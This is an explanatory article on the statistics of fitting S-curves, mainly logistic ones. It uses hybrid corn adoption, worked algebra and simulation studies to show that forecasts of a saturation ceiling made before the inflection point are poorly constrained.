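# Why S-curves fitted before the inflection point give unreliable forecasts of saturation

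## What an S-curve is and how one is fitted to forecast a limit

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster, then slows as it approaches a limit. Biologists use S-curves to describe populations filling a habitat, epidemiologists use them for the cumulative cases of an outbreak, and economists use them for the spread of new products. Forecasters also fit S-curves to growth that is still under way to predict where it will stop. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that such forecasts tend to be poor unless the data already extend past the inflection point, when growth is fastest.

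### The logistic equation

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced in 1838 as a model of population growth. It solves a differential equation, that is, an equation for the speed of growth at each moment:

y' = r y (1 - y/K)

Here y is the level at a given time and y' is the speed at which it is rising. The speed is the product of two factors. The first, r y, increases with the level, as more people own a product and can recommend it, or carry a virus and can pass it on. The second, 1 - y/K, is the damping, which is close to 1 while y is tiny compared with K and shrinks to 0 as y approaches K. At the start, the equation is therefore nearly y' = r y, and growth is almost exponential.

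Solving the equation gives the curve itself:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The growth rate r determines how fast the curve rises during its nearly exponential start and, because the logistic curve is symmetric, how quickly growth slows at the end. If r is a yearly rate, the curve takes about 4/r years to climb from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling. The inflection point t0 sets the curve's position in time, so a later t0 shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The inflection point of a logistic curve is always at half the ceiling, because y (1 - y/K) is largest there.

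### Hybrid corn in Iowa

In a well-known example from American farming, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, an economics thesis at the University of Chicago, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines, outyielded the traditional varieties. Iowa's farmers adopted it early and quickly, going from 6 per cent of their corn land in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, a later history, puts Iowa's share at 0.7 per cent in 1933 and 99.5 per cent in 1943.

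Both factors of the equation have a counterpart in Iowa. Salesmen for the largest seed company typically offered free trial seed to one farmer on each lane, hoping, according to Sutch, that the demonstration would interest the neighbours. This corresponds to the factor that makes growth depend on the level already reached. The damping factor corresponds to a limit Griliches pointed out: the supply of seed could increase exponentially, but the market for it could not, because corn land was limited.

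For Iowa he arrived at a ceiling of 100 per cent and a growth rate (he calls it the slope) of 1.02 a year, with the curve passing 10 per cent at 4.34 years before 1940. Those values put the inflection point between the 1937 and 1938 plantings. The table shows the resulting curve.

| Year | Share of acreage on the curve (%) | Gain on the year before (points) | Share as a multiple of the year before |
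|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 0.7 | | |
| 1934 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.74 |
| 1935 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.68 |
| 1936 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 2.53 |
| 1937 | 30.3 | 16.7 | 2.24 |
| 1938 | 54.7 | 24.4 | 1.80 |
| 1939 | 77.0 | 22.3 | 1.41 |
| 1940 | 90.3 | 13.3 | 1.17 |
| 1941 | 96.3 | 6.0 | 1.07 |
| 1942 | 98.6 | 2.4 | 1.02 |
| 1943 | 99.5 | 0.9 | 1.01 |

Growth is nearly exponential until about 1936, with the share multiplying by more than two and a half each year, but little land switches in this period. From 1937 to 1939 the curve is close to a straight line, and most of the state's land switches. After 1940 the curve slowly approaches the ceiling but never quite reaches it.

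Alabama's growth rate was 0.51, half of Iowa's, so the same climb took twice as long. Its ceiling was 80 per cent, and its curve did not pass a tenth of that ceiling until almost 1948, largely because seed breeders had no good hybrids for the South before the mid-1940s.

Damping is at work from the start, so the last column of the table falls from the first year. The inflection point is where the growing damping begins to outweigh the growing number of adopters. Nothing unusual happened in Iowa at that point, such as seed running out or a group of farmers refusing to buy. Adoption barely changes speed over the twelve months centred on it, staying between 23.9 and 25.5 percentage points a year on the curve, a difference too small for an agricultural survey to detect.

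Real data also deviate from the fitted curve. Iowa's recorded gain in 1937 was 21.2 points, compared with 16.7 on the curve. Sutch attributes the jump largely to the drought of 1936, when hybrids in many parts of the state yielded about double what other corn did. A similar deviation could have hidden the turn from anyone watching for it, since the curve's gain for 1939 is only two points smaller than its gain for 1938. The gain for 1940 is unmistakably smaller, but by then nine-tenths of the land had changed over. Predicting the turn in advance is even harder. As Sandberg and colleagues note, signs of weakening growth before the inflection point do not establish when the peak will come, or even whether it will.

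### Gompertz and Bass curves

Other S-curves have their inflection point elsewhere. The Gompertz curve, y(t) = K exp(-a exp(-bt)), comes from an actuary's 1825 work on human mortality. Its inflection point is at K/e, about 37 per cent of the ceiling, and it approaches the ceiling more gradually than it rises from zero. The Bass curve, which Frank Bass devised in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables, separates buyers who decide on their own (at a rate p) from buyers who imitate others (at a rate q). Its inflection point is at a fraction 1/2 - p/(2q) of the ceiling, which is a little under half when q is much larger than p.

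The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve has a large effect on the forecast limit. Even if a forecaster knew that growth had just peaked, at a total of 1,000 units, the limit would be 2,000 units on a logistic curve and about 2,700 on a Gompertz curve.

Griliches used the logistic curve as a "summary device", a slightly more sophisticated sort of average, and did not claim that hybrid corn obeyed a logistic law. He called the choice of formula somewhat arbitrary and said that another common S-curve, the cumulative normal, would have looked almost the same over the usual range of data. He chose the logistic because it was simpler to fit and easier to interpret.

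### Least squares, noise and confidence intervals

Fitting a curve means choosing K, r and t0 so that the curve runs as close as possible to the observations, usually by least squares. For each trial set of values, this method measures the gap between each observation and the curve at that date, squares the gaps so that those above and below the curve don't cancel out, and adds up the squares. The best fit is the set of values with the smallest total, and a computer can search for it by trying many sets.

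In the 1950s, Griliches used a method that needed only simple arithmetic. If P is the share of land under hybrids and the ceiling K is known, ln(P / (K - P)) rises along a straight line with slope r, which can be fitted by least squares. Iowa's share was 6 per cent in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940, which gives values of -2.75 and 2.20. A line through those two points rises by 0.99 a year, close to the 1.02 he got from the full series. The method requires a value for K first, and Griliches chose it by eye. He plotted the shares on special graph paper and varied the ceiling until the points lay roughly on a line. Choosing K this way caused no problem in Iowa, where adoption was complete.

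The scatter of the observations around the curve is called noise. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* attributes it to measurement error and to the fact that no real process follows an S-curve exactly. Three readings would determine the three parameters of a logistic curve if there were no noise, just as two points determine a line. A curve can still be fitted to three noisy readings, but slightly different noise would have produced a different curve with a different ceiling.

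A confidence interval shows how much noise in the data could affect an estimate. It is a range of values for a parameter, calculated by a rule that would capture the true value in a stated proportion of cases, usually 95 per cent, if one collected the data repeatedly with fresh noise each time. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from two standard errors below the estimate to two above, where the standard error is the typical size of the error that noise causes. The largest standard error for any state's growth rate in the hybrid corn study is 0.06, so Iowa's rate of 1.02 has an interval no wider than about 0.90 to 1.14.

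That interval is reassuring about the growth rate, but it doesn't include any uncertainty about the ceiling, because Griliches fixed the ceiling before calculating the interval. Any confidence interval also depends on the assumption that the real process belongs to the chosen family of curves. If it doesn't, which statisticians call misspecification, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value, because it accounts only for random variation in the data and not for a wrong formula.

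### Describing a finished curve and forecasting an unfinished one

A forecaster fits an S-curve to growth in progress to estimate how high it will go and when it will slow down. The height is K. The timing can mean t0, after which each year's gain shrinks, or the date when the curve is close enough to its ceiling for practical purposes. On a logistic curve, the second date can be calculated from t0 and r, since the level reaches 90 per cent of K about 2.2/r years after t0.

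K sometimes has an obvious upper bound, but the actual ceiling may be lower. Farmers cannot plant hybrids on more than all their corn land, for example, but they may stop short of that. Crozier makes the same point about smartphones, which some adults will never buy. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that adoption in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 per cent, because hybrid seed was not profitable on their poorer, unirrigated land. He added that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise the ceiling. A forecast of K therefore also assumes that the conditions behind K will hold.

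People still use S-curves because exponential growth cannot go on for ever, and it usually ends sooner than they expect. Between 1933 and 1935, the share of Iowa's corn land planted with hybrids nearly tripled each year. Had it kept that pace, hybrids would have covered one and a half times the state's corn land by 1938. Anyone extrapolating growth therefore needs a way to model the slowdown. An S-curve does this with only three parameters and a plausible mechanism, in which growth leads to more growth until something runs short.

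S-curves also fit completed histories very well. Griliches measured fit by r², the proportion of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for, and it ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the 31 states. He warned readers to treat these figures with caution because he had calculated them on the transformed data and left out readings below 5 and above 95 per cent of the ceiling. Iowa's curve nonetheless matches the shares recorded for 1933 and 1943 to within a tenth of a percentage point, although both lie outside the range he used. Griliches found similar shapes in the spread of combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

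A good fit to a complete record shows that an S-curve can describe that record, but forecasting requires more. Sandberg and colleagues call fitting a complete record backcasting, and they say it differs from forecasting in which data are missing. If half of Iowa's yearly readings had been missing at random, the rest would still have covered the start, middle and end of the curve, and the fit would have changed little. A forecaster is missing all the future readings, including every one from the period when damping is strong.

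At the end of 1936, a forecaster in Iowa would have had only a few years of data, in which hybrid seed had never covered much more than 14 per cent of corn land, if Griliches's curve is a fair guide. The forecaster would have had to infer a ceiling seven times as high from years when the limited supply of corn land had scarcely begun to slow adoption.

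## What theory says early data can reveal about the ceiling

Early in a logistic curve, the ceiling K affects the data only through a small gap between the curve and the exponential it initially follows. Algebra gives the exact size of that gap and shows how badly a little noise can distort an estimate of K.

### The shortfall from exponential growth

Long before the inflection point, exp(-r(t - t0)) is far greater than 1. The 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula then makes little difference, and the curve nearly coincides with the exponential

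A exp(rt), where A = K exp(-r t0)

Dividing the logistic formula by this exponential leaves 1 / (1 + exp(r(t - t0))). The share of the ceiling already reached, y/K, is 1 / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0))). These two fractions always add up to 1, so

y / (A exp(rt)) = 1 - y/K

The percentage by which a logistic curve has fallen below its initial exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. Griliches's curve for Iowa was at 2 per cent of its ceiling in 1934, so it was 2 per cent below the exponential. By 1936 it was 13.6 per cent below.

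Every early reading depends heavily on the growth rate r and the starting level A, so a forecaster can estimate both fairly well even from noisy data. The ceiling K affects early readings only through their shortfall from exponential growth, and a forecaster who doesn't know r in advance will attribute part of that shortfall to a lower r.

A logistic curve with ceiling K = 100, growth rate r = 1 and midpoint t0 = 0 has values of 1.80, 4.74 and 11.92 at t = -4, -3 and -2. These are 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9 per cent below the exponential 100e^t, which the curve follows early on. Someone who had only the readings would have to estimate the growth rate from them. The level multiplies by 2.64 in the first step, which would suggest 12.51 for the third reading, and the actual value is 4.7 per cent below that rather than 11.9. An exponential fitted to all three readings, with a growth rate of 0.946, passes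 within 1.6 per cent of each of them, even though an exponential has no ceiling.

### An error of 5 per cent in one reading

Taking reciprocals gives a way to calculate K from three noise-free readings. The logistic formula becomes

1/y = 1/K + exp(-rt)/A

which is a constant plus a term that shrinks by the same factor at each equal step of time. If u1, u2 and u3 are the reciprocals of three equally spaced readings, eliminating the shrinking term gives

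1/K = (u1 u3 - u2²) / (u1 + u3 - 2 u2)

In the example, the reciprocals are 0.55598, 0.21086 and 0.08389. The numerator is 0.00218 and the denominator is 0.218, so 1/K is 0.01 and K is 100, the correct value. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, 0.0466 and 0.0445, so a small error in either changes the result greatly. The table shows the effect of a 5 per cent error in the last reading, in either direction, for the early readings and for three readings that span the inflection point.

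| Times of the readings | Error in the last reading | Estimated K | Estimated t0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -4, -3, -2 | none | 100 | 0 |
| -4, -3, -2 | 5% too low | 48 | -0.9 |
| -4, -3, -2 | 5% too high | no finite ceiling | none |
| -2, 0, 2 | none | 100 | 0 |
| -2, 0, 2 | 5% too low | 93 | -0.15 |
| -2, 0, 2 | 5% too high | 108 | 0.15 |

When all the readings are early, a 5 per cent error downwards in the last one halves the estimated ceiling and brings the estimated inflection point forward from 2.0 to about 1.1 time units after the last observation. The same error upwards makes the level grow by a slightly larger multiple in the second step than in the first. No logistic curve does that, so the formula gives a negative value for 1/K. An error of 1 per cent downwards or upwards would put K at 83 or 126 respectively, instead of 100. Once the readings extend past the inflection point, a 5 per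 cent error in the last one changes the estimated ceiling by at most 8 per cent.

### A valley of equally good fits

Very different ceilings fit the early readings about equally well, as long as the inflection point shifts too. The early readings determine A, which equals K exp(-r t0), so a higher ceiling K needs a later inflection point t0. Doubling K delays the inflection point by about 0.69/r, the time the early exponential takes to double. The next table gives the best-fitting r and t0 for a range of assumed ceilings, using the same three early readings without any error.

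| Assumed K | Best r | Inflection point, in time units after the last reading | Largest miss at any reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.8% |
| 100 (true) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 2.8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 1.4% |
| no ceiling | 0.95 | never | 1.6% |

All five curves pass within 2 per cent of every reading. Sandberg and colleagues mapped the fitting error for every pair of K and t0 on a slightly noisy curve. At first, a very wide range of pairs fitted equally well. As more data arrived, the range shrank to a long, narrow band, and a single best pair stood out only once the data covered enough of the curve.

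Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how tightly data constrain a parameter, explains the trench. It depends on how much a reading would change if one parameter changed slightly. If the initial exponential stays fixed and the ceiling K rises by one unit, the curve rises by (y/K)² units. That is 0.01 units when the curve is at a tenth of its ceiling and 0.81 units at nine-tenths. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, derive almost the same expression for a curve with a fixed starting level, and note that a reading far below the ceiling may provide no information about it.

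The growth rate has the opposite pattern. Raising r by 0.01 raises the level by about t(1 - y/K) per cent, with t counted from the start of the data. The effect grows during the early climb and shrinks towards zero near the ceiling, because a curve that has levelled off is at K however fast it got there. Sandberg and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis by Daly and colleagues of a model of S-shaped growth, in which early readings were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, and the reverse was true after the inflection point.

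A reading's information about the ceiling, K, is the square of its sensitivity to K divided by the variance of its noise, and the information in a set of readings is the sum of these values. If r and A are already known and the noise is the same size all along the curve, a reading at a tenth of the ceiling holds one ten-thousandth as much information about K as a reading at the ceiling. If the noise is instead proportional to the level, it holds one-hundredth as much.

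Having to estimate r and A as well makes the estimate of K even less certain. With several unknown parameters, Fisher information becomes a matrix, which also shows how far a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. K, t0 and r can change together in a way that leaves the curve nearly the same at every observed date, so the information in that direction is close to zero.

### Why an honest interval may have no upper end

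Profile likelihood covers the whole range of possible ceilings, whereas Fisher information describes the fit only near the best estimate. The forecaster fixes K at a trial value, refits r and t0, records how good the fit is, and repeats this for other values of K. The 95 per cent interval consists of every K whose fit is not significantly worse than the best one. If the noise is normally distributed, these are the values for which the sum of squared errors, with errors measured in standard deviations of the noise, is at most 3.84 above its minimum.

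In the three-reading example, suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The interval for K then starts at about 22, not quite twice the last reading, and has no upper end. This is because the best fit approaches the pure exponential as K increases without limit, and the exponential's sum of squared misses is only 0.15. With the same noise, readings at t = -2, 0 and 2 give an interval from about 86 to 121.

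The early interval would have an upper end only if the noise were below about 1 per cent. Averaging could reduce the noise that far, but it would take 25 readings at each of the three dates, and their errors would have to be independent.

An interval based on Fisher information is misleading here. For the early readings, it gives K a standard error of about 240, so the usual two standard errors either side of 100 run from -380 to 580. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is spurious. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) explain in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* that measures based on Fisher information assume the quality of the fit falls off roughly as a parabola on both sides of the best estimate. In this case, it falls steeply towards low ceilings and hardly at all towards high ones.

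Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, show the same one-sided result for tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. They simulated spheroids growing from a radius of 10 micrometres to about 320, and fitted logistic curves to the radius. With 22 readings spread over 21 days, the interval for the maximum radius had both a lower and an upper bound. They then took 22 readings from only the first five days, and cut the noise to a tenth so that the growth rate would be about as well determined as before. This time the interval had no upper bound. The readings showed only that the maximum radius would be larger than any observed by the fifth day, when the spheroids had reached about a sixth of their final radius.

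Estimates of the ceiling can remain imprecise even with data from beyond the inflection point. Sharp and colleagues simulated the regrowth of a coral reef and estimated the growth rate, r, and the ceiling, K, from 30 readings, half taken early and half when the curve had reached about 83 per cent of K. The 95 per cent region had an upper limit for K but was still, in their words, "extremely wide". Simulation is needed to determine how far along the curve the data must extend for a useful fit.

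### Weakly identified and unidentifiable parameters

In all these examples the ceiling is weakly identified. Noise-free data would determine it, however early they were collected, but with realistic noise, very different ceilings fit about equally well. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), a paper on models of tumour growth, uses a logistic curve fitted only to data from the exponential phase as its example of how limited data can fail to determine a model's parameters.

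A parameter is unidentifiable if even unlimited, noise-free data of the given kind could not fix it. Biologists call this structural non-identifiability, and they call weak identification practical non-identifiability. Liu and colleagues give an example from cell cultures, in which cells divide at a rate r that falls with crowding and also die at a constant rate d:

y' = r y (1 - y/K) - d y

With a division rate r = 0.45 an hour, a death rate d = 0.15 an hour and K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre, the population follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.30 an hour and levels off at 2,600 cells per square millimetre. A culture with no deaths, r = 0.30 and K = 2,600 follows exactly the same curve, so even perfect cell counts continued until growth stops cannot distinguish the two. The level at which growth stops can be identified from the counts, but the division and death rates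 cannot.

It matters to a forecaster whether a parameter is weakly identified or unidentifiable. More or better data of the same kind can, in principle, fix weak identification, but an unidentifiable parameter requires a different kind of data or an additional assumption.

### Damping that starts late

Three perfect readings determine a logistic ceiling only because the logistic formula ties the end of the curve to its beginning. Sandberg and colleagues dropped the formula and asked what early data reveal about S-curves in general. They wrote the growth equation as

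y' = r H(y) y

where H(y) is the damping function. It starts at 1 when y is 0 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Between those points it may have almost any shape, provided that y H(y), and so the speed of growth, has a single peak. In the logistic case H(y) = 1 - y/K, a straight line.

They then considered another simple damping function:

H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/K)

The expression equals the smaller of 1 and 2 - 2y/K. Up to half the ceiling it equals 1, so growth is undamped and exactly exponential. Beyond that it falls in a straight line to 0. Growth slows once y passes the halfway point, which is therefore also the inflection point. The slowdown is abrupt, and the curve rises from half its ceiling to 90 per cent of it in a time of 1.1/r, in which exponential growth would have doubled y about one and a half times.

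Below K/2, K has no effect on the curve. Two such curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 are identical until the level reaches 500. A forecaster with infinitely many perfect readings below that point could conclude only that the ceiling is at least twice the highest level so far. Such data cannot identify the ceiling or the date and height of the inflection point.

Even data that run all the way to the inflection point may not reveal the ceiling. In another of their examples, four curves have the same logistic damping up to the inflection point, at a level of 0.5, after which the damping falls to 0 at a different speed for each. The curves are identical up to that point but level off at 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67.

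Sandberg and colleagues present damping functions with a sharp corner as crude approximations to many real cases. The spheroid model that Browning and Simpson used for their simulations is one example. Its cells multiply at full speed as long as enough nutrient reaches the centre of the spheroid. With the values chosen for the simulations, this holds up to a radius of 120 micrometres, and until then growth is exactly exponential. None of the quantities that set the final radius of about 320 micrometres has any effect during this phase, so measuring the radius then could not reveal where growth will stop.

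Differences between groups of people can have the same effect. Accounts of how technologies spread commonly divide adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The ceiling is the sum of all five groups, but the early data come only from the first two. If the technology spreads differently among them than among everyone else, their adoption contains no information about where the total will level off.

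Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 per cent. The groups differed in immunity and in how long infected people took to become infectious, and these settings were quite different in the two outbreaks. The curves of total cases nonetheless coincided for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Any forecast made from case numbers during those 18 days should have been the same for both outbreaks, so it would have been badly wrong for at least one.

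### How the choice of formula creates certainty

The damping function, H(y) = y'/(r y), is the current proportional growth rate divided by the initial one, so it can in principle be measured as growth proceeds. Fitting a logistic curve to early data amounts to drawing a straight line through the first few points of H and extending it until it reaches 0. Noise affects where the line is drawn, since the growth rate is a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Extending the line assumes that it stays straight, and nothing in the early data supports that assumption.

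Suppose a forecaster knows that the proportional growth rate has dropped to 90 per cent of its initial value by the time the level, y, reaches 10 units. In the logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional to 1 - y/K, where K is the ceiling, so the ceiling is 100. Richards' model, a common generalisation of the logistic curve, uses 1 - (y/K)^b instead, where the exponent b sets how suddenly the growth rate falls. The same observation then puts the ceiling at about 32 if b = 2 and at 1,000 if b = 1/2. Perfect readings at several levels would distinguish these cases, but the differences between them would be as small as the slowdown itself and as easily lost in noise.

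Choosing the logistic family therefore rules out most possible ceilings before the forecaster looks at the data. The fit may then produce a narrow interval, but it is narrow because of that choice. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". If early data carry little information about the ceiling, assuming a family of curves in which they determine it does not add the missing information.

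Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, showed how misleading such precision can be, though for estimates of the growth rate rather than the ceiling. In one experiment, they simulated cell cultures using Richards' model with b = 2 and a true growth rate of 1 a day, then fitted an ordinary logistic curve. The fits looked excellent and the growth-rate estimates were precise, but their intervals missed the true value. The intervals for cultures started at a tenth and at half of the ceiling did not overlap, so a biologist would have concluded that the two cultures contained different cells.

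Another simulation imitated a scratch assay, in which researchers clear a strip through a layer of cells and watch the gap close. It recorded only the average density of the whole layer, and the logistic model did not account for the gap. With five readings at each date, the estimated growth rate was 0.67 (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 0.70), and with 200 readings it was 0.693 (0.689 to 0.697). Forty times as much data made the interval much narrower without bringing it meaningfully closer to 1.

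Browning and colleagues then allowed the damping to follow any smooth function, with a mild preference for shapes close to the logistic one, and used the data to narrow the choice. With 200 readings at each date, the estimate was 0.998, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.05. This interval was more than ten times as wide as the logistic one, but it contained the true value. The extra width reflects uncertainty about the damping function, and additional readings of average density reduced that uncertainty only slowly.

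In the first experiment, the cultures that started at half the ceiling never passed through the low densities at which the growth rate applies. Fits with a fixed damping formula still gave precise estimates of that rate, but when the researchers left the shape of the damping open, the plausible values spanned several orders of magnitude. They call the precision of the other fits "artifactual" because it came from the choice of model and from prior assumptions. A forecaster who estimates a ceiling from early data faces the same problem at the other end of the curve, and has little basis for a precise estimate without independent grounds for the damping formula.

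## Simulations of how much of the curve a fit needs

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true ceiling, K, adds noise to points on the curve, fits a curve to them and compares the fitted ceiling with the true one. Repeating this many times shows how large the error in K usually is and how it shrinks as the data cover more of the curve.

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at t = 0. He took 16 random times between -5 and -2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the curve's values. He tried to fit 1,000 such samples, but his software stopped with an error because it could not find a best fit. It failed again with times from -5 to 0, which extend to the inflection point. With times up to 2, when the curve is at 88 per cent of its ceiling, the fits worked and gave ceilings from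 0.83 to 1.70. With times up to 3, the ceilings ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Using more points narrowed these ranges but did not make the fits converge when the times ended at -2 or 0.

### Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb

Alain Debecker, a mathematician, and Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, got a more encouraging result from a much larger study. They used a program to generate artificial histories along S-curves, with random deviations, and then tried to recover the original curves. They varied the number of data points, the size of the error on each point and the share of the curve that the points covered. They fitted by minimising chi-square, a version of least squares that divides the squared gap between each point and the fitted curve by the variance of that point's noise, so that precise points count for more. They produced tables in which a forecaster can look up the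 likely error in each parameter.

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports about 35,000 fits and gives a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error in K will be less than 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. Modis (2007), in the commentary *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeats the rule with 95 per cent confidence and 40,000 fits, which lowers the expected failure rate from one in ten to one in twenty. The 1994 figures are safer to use because they come from the study itself.

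The rule doesn't include the number of readings, although the study varied it. A Fisher information calculation suggests how much the number matters. The table assumes 20 readings, evenly spaced in time between 2 per cent of the ceiling and the share shown, with independent errors proportional to the level.

| Share of the ceiling at the last reading | Standard error of K, 10% noise | Standard error of K, 5% noise |
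|---|---|---|
| one third | about 50% | about 25% |
| one half | 26% | 13% |
| 60% | 19% | 9% |
| 90% | 7% | 3.5% |

To forecast within 20 per cent of the true saturation level nine times in ten, a forecaster needs a standard error of about 12 per cent. Twenty readings covering half the curve nearly achieve that if the noise is 5 per cent, but with 10 per cent noise it takes about a hundred. The rule therefore looks optimistic for a typical series of yearly figures. The entries for a third of the curve also understate the uncertainty, because Fisher information does not reflect how far the interval for K can extend upwards.

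Cook's failures with half the curve contradict Debecker and Modis's rule less sharply than they seem to. The rule applies to readings that are all accurate to within 10 per cent, but Cook's noise was the same size along the whole curve, so at t = -4 it was nearly three times the level he was trying to measure. He also reported the most extreme of 1,000 estimates, which is a stricter standard than the range containing 90 per cent of estimates.

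Debecker and Modis also found that fits with a lower growth rate had a higher ceiling. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a page of extracts from Modis's 1992 book *Prediction*, includes his interpretation that fast growth goes with a low ceiling, like a candle burning at both ends. This is doubtful because fits to noisy data show the same correlation even when every sample comes from the same curve. Estimation error alone can therefore produce the correlation, so it is not evidence that things that grow faster have lower ceilings. Hybrid corn in Alabama is a counterexample, since both its growth rate and its ceiling were lower than in Iowa.

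### The fitted inflection point follows the forecaster

Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak with an agent-based model, which represents individual people infecting one another. They fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases on successive dates. The true inflection came at about day 20. Until then, the fits tended to place it close to the date of the forecast, so they repeatedly implied that new cases were about to peak. The fits became stable only in the middle of the outbreak.

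Early fits also tend to place the inflection near today's date and the ceiling near twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection.

If nothing is known about the scale of K, and the current level is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and K, the median estimate of K is twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues treat such an estimate as a lower bound, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top and is least likely to be halfway up. Iowa's curve, for example, took only about two years to go from a quarter of its ceiling to three quarters.

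Modis noticed the same tendency in his own work, which by 2007 included some 15,000 to 20,000 fits to real data. He writes that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. The likely reason is that the data only limit how early the inflection point can be. An inflection well before the last reading would show as a bend, but one at or after the last reading would leave almost no trace. When noise makes growth appear to weaken, the best fit often puts the inflection point near the earliest date the data permit, and that date moves later with each new reading.

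To compensate, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. He called this bad luck and noted that it was within the error his tables allow.

### Fits that return no ceiling

When noise instead makes growth look as if it is speeding up, the software returns an error or an implausibly large K. A forecaster will probably distrust this result and either drop the fit or wait for another reading. Cook says the natural first response to such an error is to tweak the code until it converges, but that the failure is sometimes a sign of having posed the wrong problem. If people publish only the fits that give a believable ceiling, the published forecasts come disproportionately from data in which noise looked like slowing growth.

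The three early readings from the algebra above, at t = -4, -3 and -2 on a curve with K = 100 and r = 1, show how large this effect could be. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, about 65 per cent of samples give a finite ceiling and 35 per cent give none. If "no ceiling" counts as an estimate above 100, the median estimate across all the samples is 100, the true value. Among the samples with a finite ceiling, 77 per cent of the estimates are too low. Discarding the samples with no ceiling therefore lowers the median estimate from 100 to about 50.

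With readings at t = -2, 0 and 2, almost every sample gives a finite ceiling, so almost none have to be discarded. Discarding samples is a problem with early data, which is when forecasts are most wanted.

This arithmetic uses an invented example, so it is not evidence of how often real forecasters discard such fits. It does show that a collection of early forecasts could tend to underestimate saturation even if every fit was done correctly.

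### A test with a helpful prior

Sandberg and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method, which always returns an answer. The forecaster starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each parameter value before seeing any data, and updates it with the readings to get a posterior. They took five readings, at t = -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1, from a true curve with K = 1, r = 1 and t0 = 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The prior was uniform over K from 0 to 2, r from 0 to 4 and t0 from -4 to 4. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

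The average estimate of K was 0.88 when r was unknown and 1.04 when the forecaster knew that r was 1. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the underlying process improves the forecast. An average of 1.04 looks accurate for data that stop at 27 per cent of the ceiling, and it seems to conflict with the algebra for early readings.

Most of the accuracy came from the prior, which ranged from 0 to 2 and was therefore centered on the correct ceiling of 1. A forecaster who ignored all five readings and reported the middle of the prior would have been exactly right in all 500 trials. The prior also ruled out every ceiling above 2, which removed the extremely high estimates that make early fits unreliable.

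The readings could hardly have corrected a bad prior. Without noise they are 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.119 and 0.269, so the first three are smaller than the noise. An exponential with no ceiling passes within 0.006 of all five, about a ninth of the noise. Even with r fixed at 1, an exponential that matches the last reading misses the one before it by only 0.02. If the prior had run from 0 to 10, the estimate from the same data would have been pulled toward 5, the middle of that range.

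Averaging over 500 trials also makes the fits look more reliable than they would be in practice, since a forecaster has only one set of data. Sandberg and colleagues say that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger. They give standard deviations of 0.14 with r unknown and 0.19 with r known. If these describe the spread between trials, the typical error of one estimate, including bias, was about 0.18 with r unknown and 0.19 with r known. Knowing r moved the average closer to the true value but did not make individual forecasts more accurate.

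A commenter on Cook's post tried much wider priors and far more data. With 10,000 readings between t = -5 and t = -2, the 90 per cent interval for the growth rate was 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

### Goodness of fit does not identify the family

In all the tests with artificial logistic data, the forecaster knew that the curve was logistic. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, dropped that assumption. They simulated data sets from known processes and tested whether measures of fit could identify the model that produced each one. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". They also wrote that the usual policy of finding the appropriate model and then forecasting with it is difficult, if not impossible, to put into practice.

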